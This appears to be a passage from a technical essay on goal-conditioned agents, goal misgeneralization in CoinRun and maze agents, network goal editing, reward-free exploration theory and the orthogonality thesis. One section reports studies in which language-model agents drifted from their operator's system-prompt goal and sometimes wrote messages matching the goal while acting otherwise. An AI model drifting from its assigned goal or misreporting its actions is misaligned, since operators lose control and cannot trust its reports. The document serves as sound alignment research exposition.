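If the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 8 cm to the left with one, then with ω = 3 it moves 10 + 3 × (8 − 10) = 4 cm to the left, and with ω = 6 it moves 2 cm to the right. With a separate network for the image-only action, the method raised π0.5's success at the requested tasks from 13.2 to 21.7 percent and cut its rate of doing the old task from 60.9 to 36.2 percent. Exaggerating the instruction's effect can't help much if the instruction barely changes the action, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4 to 2.1 percent.

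The Goal suite suggests that a more basic remedy is to train on several tasks in each scene. Hindsight relabeling does this as a side effect, since eight attempts in the same kitchen can yield several different instructions. But the models have to train in the scenes where they will be used, so this remedy changes their weights.

### Goals that slip during a long task

Language-model agents have a different weakness, because they receive the goal as a sentence in the same stream of text as everything else they encounter, and other sentences in that stream can suggest other goals. A robot arm trained with hindsight experience replay, by contrast, gets its goal through a separate input that holds the same numbers at every step.

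In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents keep to the goal in their system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes. In one condition, the agents came under pressure to pursue a competing goal. All of them drifted to some extent, whichever of two goals the prompt assigned. Adding sentences such as "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" reduced the drift considerably.

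In another condition, the agents had to pursue one goal for a while as a means to another, such as making profits first in order to cut emissions later. The longer an agent spent on the first goal, the more it kept pursuing it afterwards. All the agents showed this effect, though its size varied a lot between models. This seems to blur Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals, since the agents came to pursue a means partly as an end.

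*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) continues this work with newer models. In one experiment, a new model took over an agent's run after the earlier steps had put pressure on the goal, and the researchers measured drift over the new model's first ten steps. They also compared a system prompt with an explicit instruction to use the entire budget, including stocks the agent already held, to one without it. GPT-5-Mini kept to the goal consistently only with the explicit prompt. Most other models drifted about as much or slightly less with the explicit prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more.

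With the vaguer prompt, agents often wrote messages that matched the assigned goal but took actions that did not. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity in the prompt, so some of what looks like drift may be a different reading of the request. Goals given as coordinates avoid this problem, because if the goal is a point on a table and the box ends up elsewhere, the agent has failed.

An operator can change a language agent's goal by editing one line, with no retraining, and the agent keeps its general skill. In this practical sense, the goal is separable from competence. But because the agent takes its goal from text, other text can change the goal too, including text the agent itself has produced.

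### How much a sentence adds

A sentence can express requests that three coordinates can't, such as to avoid a glass, push a box as far as possible, or "tell me if there isn't one". Hindsight relabeling also becomes less limited, because a model given the video of an attempt can evaluate the whole history and not only the final state.

In practice the labels are narrower. The prompt for relabeling robot attempts asks which objects the gripper touched, where they went and how they ended up, and requires a single instruction of under 20 words. Most of the labels must therefore describe the positions of objects, as they did for the robot arm in 2017. Prohibitions are also awkward labels. An attempt that knocked nothing over satisfies "without touching the glass", but also "without touching the lamp" and countless others, and it gives no practice at avoiding a glass that was in the way. The web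 agents' labels are more varied. Ding sorted requests into 18 types and found that the relabeled ones covered 14 of them, including price comparisons and searches across several sites, while the original successes covered 11.

An agent also accepts many more sentences than it can act on. Zhou and colleagues tested a model that could reliably follow an instruction to put a bowl on the stove and another to turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when they joined the two into one instruction.

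## CoinRun and other agents that receive no goal input

Many reinforcement-learning agents receive no goal as input, whether as coordinates or as a sentence. An agent that plays a video game, for example, receives the screen and chooses actions, and whatever goal it has is stored in its weights. Researchers can't test such an agent by giving it a different goal, but they can change its surroundings so that the intended goal and some other goal no longer call for the same behavior, and see which one the agent follows.

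### A coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

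This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The reward function was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favor the first over the second. The robot arms that reached for a familiar object regardless of the instruction may have failed for a similar reason, since the scene alone was enough to identify the task during training.

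A success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved right, jumping at random, got the coin in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

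A little variety in training prevents much of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often at test time, and more variety helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner in training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

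Two CoinRun agents can therefore have nearly the same training and similar skill at jumping and dodging, while one pursues the coin and the other pursues the end of the level. This favors separability, because the same skills can serve either goal. Armstrong and colleagues changed the goal of an agent that had already learned to play. Their proprietary method, ACE, compares images from the training levels with images from 50 new levels and proposes two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looks at an example of each and picks one. The agent then trained on the chosen reward for only 100,000 more steps, compared with 200 million in ordinary training, and got the coin in 71.7 percent of the test levels.

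### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it can no longer act sensibly. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability, and in slides on the work they demonstrate it by changing the contrast of the CoinRun screen. In CoinRun, they count a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it misses the coin but reaches the end.

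They also give a general definition, based on an idea of Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. Either an agent was pursuing some reward function R, or a *device* was following a fixed rule d, such as "turn left at every wall". Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or rules that might apply:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

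where η is how likely each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low but the first probability is larger, the policy is pursuing a goal, only not the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid:

| Path | Reward | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | High | 0.9999 |
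| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | Low | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from a new start until it meets a familiar route | Low | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | High | 0.9999 |

The definition separates the second path from the third, although both usually miss the goal. But the researchers wrote the rules that generated these paths, so the check doesn't involve a trained network. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun they had to judge the agent's goal from its behavior.

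The distinction between capability failures and goal failures matters because greater skill may fix the first and worsen the second. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the environment and a model of the reward. A more accurate environment model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

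### Many goals fit the same reward

Going right was only one of the goals consistent with CoinRun's reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how valuable each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor had learned the same goal, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the actor and critic had learned different goals from the same reward, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

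In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, earning a reward for each chest it opens. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was good play. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tried to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though that was more than it could use. It sometimes also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that show how many keys it holds. Like the language-model agents that went on pursuing profits, it seems to have come to treat a means, here collecting keys, as something like an end.

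Chance can also decide which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently generalizing by color rather than shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version. The network receives separate values for red, green and blue. Because yellow is a mixture of red and green, an agent can learn to find the line from either the red or the green values, and both work perfectly in training.

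One hundred agents, trained identically except for their random seed, chose between a red line and a green line on a black background. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred green kept their skill at navigating, while those that preferred red lost some of it. Among another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who had trained only a few agents would probably have missed this preference.

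Training for the highest average reward gives an agent little incentive to learn the intended goal if levels that distinguish it from other goals are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.1 percent of the best possible average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training based on *regret*, the gap between an agent's reward in a level and the best policy's reward there. If training minimizes the largest expected regret over all levels, a rare level matters as much as a common one. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on randomized levels, though they did not always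 find the policy that minimizes the largest regret.

### A second goal on top of the first

If an agent's goal is in its weights, the obvious way to change it is more training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what remains of the first goal after training on a second. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes and earn a reward for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, which makes 108 agents including the originals. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

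They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Four colors and six shapes, some of them new to the agents, gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Although nothing in training determined how an agent should choose, its choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 90 percent of the rest.

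The agents pursued some features of their training object more than others. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses of other colors much more than for other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond did the reverse. Shape usually mattered more than color. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the least.

Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than agents usually do, and it also gained a preference for crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal interfered with the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

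Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts these preferences from the list of training goals alone. It gives each feature a value and adds up an object's feature values to get the object's value v. The predicted probability that the agent reaches the object, when the only alternative is reaching nothing, is e^v/(1 + e^v). The method then simulates training on these few values instead of on the network's 4.8 million weights. If u is the list of feature values and φ marks the features of the training goal with a 1 and all others with a 0, a full stage of training changes u to approximately

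$$u + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\varphi^{\top} M \varphi}\, M\varphi,$$

where v is the goal's value before the stage. The stage raises this value to 1/τ, about 1.43 in the fitted model, and then stops. The matrix M sets how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others.

In the fitted model, the speeds are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Ignoring the effects between features and starting every value at 0, training on a red cross shares out 1.43 in the ratio 4.5 to 8.9. An agent that trained on a red diamond first already values red at 0.81, so a red cross needs only another 0.63, and the cross gets about two thirds of it:

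| Training goals | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The second agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross slightly more than half the time, even though it was most recently trained on a cross. The simplified model thus reproduces the persistence of the old goal, the weaker learning of the new one, and the effect of training order.

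To test the full method, the researchers added agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298. The method has 57 fitted numbers, which are the same for all the agents. These are its average errors in predicting the agents' choices, where 0 would be perfect:

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 |
| Ignoring every goal except the last | 0.204 |
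| Guessing at random | 0.368 |

An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, but their order adds little on average. When the researchers fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted agents trained in two stages fairly well, with an error of 0.185.

Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, so the skill of getting through mazes carried over. But retraining left these agents with a mixture of old and new goals, whereas a goal-conditioned agent gets a new g that replaces the old one. This counts against goals being separable from competence in practice when agents learn their goals through training, at least for small networks in mazes. Brown and Young used a single seed for each sequence of goals, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the differences between agents are due to chance.

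### Editing a goal inside a network

Researchers can also try to change a stored goal without training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. In new mazes, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, predict its choice in 82 percent of mazes, while always guessing the cheese is right in 71 percent. The network thus seems to have several goals that depend on the situation.

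About halfway through the network, a layer produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels with ones computed from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

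They then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes, the typical per-step probability of following the direct route to the chosen place averaged 0.65 with one edited channel and 0.70 with all 11. Moving the real cheese to that place worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

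This edit may not change a goal, because the channels may only record where the cheese is. If so, the edit gives the mouse a false location and leaves its tendency to pursue cheese unchanged. In a second experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it while the mouse was moving. The mouse then pursued the cheese much less, but it often behaved as if the cheese were not there, so the subtraction may have hidden the cheese rather than weakened the goal. Adding the difference did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more. A similar vector for the top right corner worked only when added. These edits therefore don't give researchers a way to both strengthen and weaken a goal.

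A later analysis of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels near the output that push the mouse in particular directions. When the cheese is in the familiar region, a high total in channel 121 means that the way to the cheese is up. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high total often indicates the way to the top right corner instead, and the mouse still goes up. With the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting this channel to zero raised the mouse's success from 40 to 52 percent in 1,000 mazes. The mouse still failed almost half the time because the other channels kept enough of the tendency to head for the top right.

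Researchers have had more success changing the routes of agents that plan. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added vectors to a Sokoban agent's internal activity and steered it off its default short route for whole episodes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) located the channels that hold such an agent's intended path. The values in those channels do not appear to match any discounted or penalized reward. The agent's preference for short paths comes from the way the network extends and abandons candidate paths, which is also how it solves the puzzle. That network may have no separate place where an operator could change the preference without affecting the planning.

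## What it costs to stay ready for any goal

The Sokoban network may not store its preference in a separate place, but designers can build an agent that stores its goal separately. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, described such an agent in 2023. A world model predicts what each action leads to, a reward function scores the outcomes, and a planner uses both to choose actions. An operator can change the goal by replacing only the reward function.

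Millidge argues that this flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to work out the consequences of its actions again for every decision. Most trained agents instead store these results in a policy or a value function. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a world model needs 2,000 entries, one for each action in each cell, and the planner may have to search most of them for a route to a new dock. A stored policy for one dock needs 999 entries and a single look-up per step, but it still leads to the old location if the dock moves.

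An agent trained on one reward may also fail to learn things it would need for another goal. Suppose a side door in cell 2 leads to a storeroom. An agent trained only to reach cell 1,000 has no reason to learn what is behind the door. If somebody moves the dock into the storeroom, the agent has to start exploring again.

Millidge concludes that full separation of goals from the rest of an agent is one end of a tradeoff, and that neither people nor powerful neural networks are at that end. His argument is about whether a running system can switch between arbitrary goals, so it bears on practical separability but not on Bostrom's claim about possible agents. He leaves open how steep the tradeoff is, though several formal results measure parts of it.

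### Storing the future without the goal

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a design between the planner and the stored policy. They describe each step by a short list of features, φ, such as whether the agent has just found food. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the list of weights, w, expresses the goal:

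$$r(s, a, s') = \varphi(s, a, s')^{\top} w.$$

The Q-function of a policy π then splits into two factors:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^{i} \varphi_{t+i+1} \,\Big|\, s, a\Big]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s, a)^{\top} w.$$

The first factor, ψ, contains the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows π. The goal appears only in w. The successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so an agent can learn them with ordinary methods.

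Suppose the five-cell corridor has water in cell 1 and food in cell 5, and reaching either ends the episode. The features are (food, water), and γ = 0.9. The robot has practiced two goals, so it has stored two policies, "always right" and "always left". These are its successor features in cell 2:

| First step | Then always right | Then always left |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
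| Left | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

For a new goal, the robot multiplies these lists by the new weights. It scores each action by its highest value under any stored policy, then takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalized policy improvement*, and prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the stored values are exact.

| Weights (food, water) | Value of right | Value of left | Choice |
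|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.81 | 0 | Right |
| (0, 1) | 0.81 | 1 | Left |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.5 | Right |
| (−1, −1) | −0.81 | −1 | Right |

The robot never practiced the last two goals and learns nothing new for them. With the last set of weights, it should avoid both ends. It goes right in cell 2 and, by symmetry, left in cell 4, so it walks back and forth in the middle forever, which neither stored policy does.

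Barreto and colleagues also limit how far such a policy can fall short of the best one for a new goal:

$$Q^{*}_{w}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varphi_{\max} \min_{j} \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where the w_j are the practiced goals, φ_max is the largest size of a feature list and ε is the error in the stored values. For the weights (1, 0.5), the nearest practiced goal is 0.5 away, which makes the limit 10. The robot can't earn more than 1 and in fact behaves perfectly, so the bound is very loose. It does express a reasonable expectation, that an agent should do well at a goal close to one it has practiced.

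The features must be able to express the reward. Nothing about food or water changes in cell 3, so no choice of weights can reward the robot for spending time there. A designer can add a feature for cell 3, but the robot then has to learn another successor feature for each stored policy. With one feature for every cell of a 1,000-cell corridor, each policy needs 2 million numbers, compared with 2,000 for the Q-table of a single goal. But *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves guarantees even for some rewards that the features can't express exactly.

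In one of Barreto and colleagues' tests, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the rewards for three kinds of object changed 250 times. It earned more than twice as much reward as a method that reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm practiced reaching 4 targets and also improved at reaching 8 others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test goals into them.

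A universal value function approximator does not require the reward to meet this condition, but it relies on similar goals having similar values. Borsa and colleagues combined the two designs by training one network to produce successor features for any policy in a family. The agent uses the goal both to select the policies to consider and to score them, and it can draw on either kind of generalization.

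### Exploring before anyone sets a goal

With successor features, designers choose in advance what an agent's goals can be about. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much experience an agent needs to be ready for any reward function. Their agent first explores without rewards. It is then given a reward function and has to compute a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has collected.

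Their algorithm treats every state as a temporary goal and uses an existing method to learn how to reach it. It then collects episodes with a random mixture of the resulting policies and counts how often each action led to each next state. These counts form a world model that a planner can use to find a policy for any reward. The algorithm largely ignores states that no policy can reach with reasonable probability, because they hardly affect the return.

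Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, and suppose the agent's average return must be within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, these are the numbers of episodes required in the hardest environments of a given size:

$$\text{one known reward: } \frac{S A H^{3}}{\epsilon^{2}} \qquad \text{any reward: } \frac{S^{2} A H^{3}}{\epsilon^{2}}.$$

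Jin and colleagues established the factor S², but their upper and lower bounds depended differently on H. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved a lower bound that matches the best known algorithm. Preparing for any reward therefore takes S times as much experience as learning for one known reward, or about 1,000 times as many episodes in an environment with 1,000 states.

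The extra factor comes from randomness. With one known reward, an agent needs roughly one number for each action, the average value of what follows. To be ready for every reward, it needs the probability of every next state. Suppose a button sends a robot to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and the robot has pressed it 1,000 times. If its goal was always to reach one of the first 50 rooms, its estimate of the chance will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. But a guarantee for every goal must also cover goals chosen after looking at the results of those presses, such as reaching any room that came up more than 10 times. The estimate for that goal will be about 12 points too high. Reducing this error to 1.6 points would take about 64 times as many presses, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of rooms. Hindsight replay overrates a random button for a similar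 reason, because the program chooses the goal after seeing where the robot landed.

Jin and colleagues' proof of the lower bound uses an environment with many such buttons at the ends of a branching path. A reward could lead the agent to any of them, so the agent has to study them all. In the ordinary corridor, each action taken from a given cell always leads to the same next cell, so the agent can learn how the whole corridor works by trying each action once in each cell.

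### A list of goals or every possible goal

Jin and colleagues left open whether a short list of goals, fixed in advance, would be cheaper. It is much cheaper. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave an algorithm whose cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, and later work reduced the other factors. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, reached

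$$\frac{S A H^{3} \log M}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

episodes for M known reward functions, again leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. All the goals share one model of the dynamics. For each goal, the algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well its policies do, and it practices the goals with the largest gaps between the two more often.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better than a factor of log M or S, whichever is smaller. For 1,000 states, the formulas give roughly these costs:

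| Goals the agent must be ready for | Experience, relative to one known goal |
|---|---|
| 1,000 goals on a list | 7 times |
| 1 million goals on a list | 14 times |
| Any reward function | 1,000 times |

If a goal can be any set of the 1,000 states, there are 2^1000 possible goals, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693. Millidge's tradeoff is therefore mild for an agent with a long list of possible goals, and becomes severe only when the agent must be ready for almost any goal.

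These formulas depend on the number of states, which is far too large for a robot that sees through a camera. Researchers have therefore studied environments that a limited number of features can describe. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that when both the dynamics and the rewards are linear in known features, preparing for any reward takes no more data than learning for a known one, apart from factors that depend on the length of the episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives nearly optimal bounds for a broad class of nonlinear models.

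The assumptions matter a great deal, though. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) includes a hardness result for the case where only the optimal value function is linear. Chen, Modi and colleagues proved another in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (2022), for a case where the agent has to discover the features itself. Their result also holds when the reward is known, so the difficulty there doesn't come from keeping the goal open.

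### A world model inside the policy

Jin and colleagues' agent is designed to build a world model. Training a policy directly on many goals may not avoid the work of learning one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent trained this way can pursue enough multi-step goals, its policy already determines a model of its environment.

They use "world model" to mean only the probability of each next state after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

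The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, each due now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal may offer a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

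The proof has the agent bet on the outcomes of its own actions. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, and going right from cell 3 works 70 percent of the time. The agent must try to go right from cell 3 ten times, returning after each attempt, and it can choose either the goal of succeeding at most r times or the goal of succeeding more than r times. Its first action shows which goal it chose.

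If r is 6, the second goal has a 65 percent chance of success, so a competent agent picks it. If r is 7, the first goal has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74, without looking inside the agent. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

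An agent that sometimes makes the wrong choice blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability is at most

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.7, the error bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent on goals of depth n = 100. It is the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on goals of depth 1,000. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have a good model if it can pursue long enough sequences. The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error can be almost five times as large as P, so an agent can be competent without knowing about unlikely accidents.

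They also prove that an agent that pursues only goals due at the next step need not contain any such model.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The agents still yielded accurate models, and the average error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem gives. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* provides similar evidence from a simulated two-joint arm trained on four fingertip positions. The researchers extracted a model from the agent's Q-values and used it to train nearly optimal policies for three tasks. Larger networks achieved higher returns, contained more accurate models, and led to better policies for goals the agent had not trained on.

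### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem appeared at a conference under the title *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the proof better than "need". Richens and colleagues point out that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also contain the model, in the sense that someone could extract it by querying it enough times.

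Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions and simplified the goals. Agents that choose at random must also contain a model if δ is below one half, though the estimates are less precise. For agents that don't choose at random, choices between two plain sequences are enough. On the slippery floor, an agent should prefer three successes in a row (34 percent) to one failure (30 percent), and one failure to four successes in a row (24 percent). These two choices alone place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

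The result extends to agents that can't see the full state, but Cifuentes notes that the best policy for the goals in this proof is to pick one of the two bets and then move at random. This works because the goals have no deadline and a random walk eventually gets everywhere. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose the bet. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

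A more serious limitation applies to agents that are good at some goals and bad at others, as all the agents in earlier sections were. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent's competence doesn't cover all the goals it could reach, its policy may fit a false model of the environment just as well as it fits the true one. The guarantee then holds only for the parts of the environment where the agent is nearly optimal, such as bottlenecks that many routes pass through. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with average performance over a suitable family of goals, and still recovers the effects of actions. It can't recover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in a particular case.

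All these proofs rely on giving the agent different goals and comparing its choices, which nobody can do with an agent like the one in CoinRun. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no goal or task as input and see only their own history. Any knowledge such an agent has of the environment must be in its memory, so the theorem is about what the agent remembers.

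### When many goals cost less than one

In practice, adding goals sometimes reduces the experience needed for training. The robot arm trained with hindsight experience replay learned faster with varied targets than with a single target. In theory, this can't happen with the best possible methods, because any method that learns a hundred goals has also learned each one of them, so learning one should never take more experience than learning them all. The single-target training must therefore have used experience badly. This result is evidence that ordinary training on one sparse reward is wasteful, and that adding goals is an easy way to reduce the waste.

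A specialist's advantage should be greatest when its goal involves only a small part of the world. An agent that always goes right can ignore the storeroom, which an agent that must be ready to reach any room has to know about. A specialist can ignore less when its goal has many steps. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small family of goals, about n for each probability it recovers, so an agent that can handle those already has, in principle, what it needs to plan for any other goal. Further goals then require computation but no new experience.

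The bounds above don't include that computation. Jin and colleagues' planner starts over for each reward, and Matthews and colleagues' network, which computes answers for 512 goals at once, was often worse than an ordinary one at easy goals. In some environments, staying ready for any goal takes almost nothing but computation. A chess program can have a perfect world model, since the rules are short, and still play terribly. Strong play comes from search and stored judgment about which positions tend to win. If the program's new goal is to get both knights to the far side of the board as soon as possible, its knowledge of the rules carries over completely, but much of that judgment does not.

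## From goal-conditioned agents to the orthogonality thesis

The resources needed to prepare an agent for many goals affect how practical it is to separate goals from competence, but they do not affect Bostrom's thesis. Goal-conditioned agents are relevant to the thesis because an engineer can turn one of them into many agents with the same skill and different goals.

### Many agents from one network

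The inference has four steps:

1. One set of weights can pursue many goals with similar skill.
2. If an engineer fixes the goal input at one value, the result is an agent that pursues only that goal.
3. Two agents that come from the same weights in this way have the same skill but different goals.
4. An agent's skill therefore doesn't determine its goal.

The papers on goal-conditioned agents don't seem to draw this inference explicitly. The second step takes only simple algebra. Suppose the first layer of a goal-conditioned network computes

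$$h = f(W_s s + W_g g + b),$$

where s is the state, g is the goal, W_s and W_g are tables of weights, b is a list of constants and f is an activation function. If g never changes, W_g g is also a list of constants. The engineer can add it to b and delete the goal input. The new network receives only the state, like the agent in CoinRun, and acts exactly as the old one did when its goal was g.

The corridor robot's rule depends only on the sign of g − s. With g fixed at 5, the robot computes 5 − s, and with g fixed at 1, it computes 1 − s. The two resulting robots differ by a single number. They are equally good at reaching their destinations, and neither takes a goal as input.

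The closest precedent is Arbital's story of aliens who pay people for paperclips. The number of paperclips a plan would produce doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know. The payment corresponds to the goal input of a goal-conditioned network, and an agent that wants paperclips without being paid corresponds to the network with that input removed.

The first step holds only for some goals in some systems. A simulated arm can succeed almost every time at every target on its table, but the Craftax agent reliably collected coal and never collected iron. Even where all four steps hold, they cover only skills and goals that somebody has tested. Bostrom's thesis covers almost any goal and any level of intelligence, so its defenders also have to assume that the pattern continues beyond those tests.

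### Whether following instructions is the agent's real goal

A taxi driver who goes to the airport in the morning and the station in the afternoon has the same goal all day, which is to earn money by taking people where they ask. A goal-conditioned agent might likewise have the single fixed goal of doing whatever its input specifies. If so, the second step fails, and these systems provide no evidence about agents with different final goals.

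This reading is mathematically valid. If we include the request in the state, so that a state might be "in cell 3, with a request for cell 5", one reward function covers every request. The reward is 1 when the robot's cell is the requested one and 0 otherwise.

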